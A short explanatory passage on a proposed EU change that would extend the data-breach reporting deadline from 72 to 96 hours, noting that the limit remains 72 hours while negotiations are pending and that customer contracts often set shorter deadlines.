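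The EU may extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that includes this extension and would change which breaches companies have to report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Each country would also have a single entry point for reports. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) notes that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the limit is still 72 hours. Other countries have their own rules, and customers' contracts often set shorter deadlines, so a platform should keep a list of whom to call for each customer.
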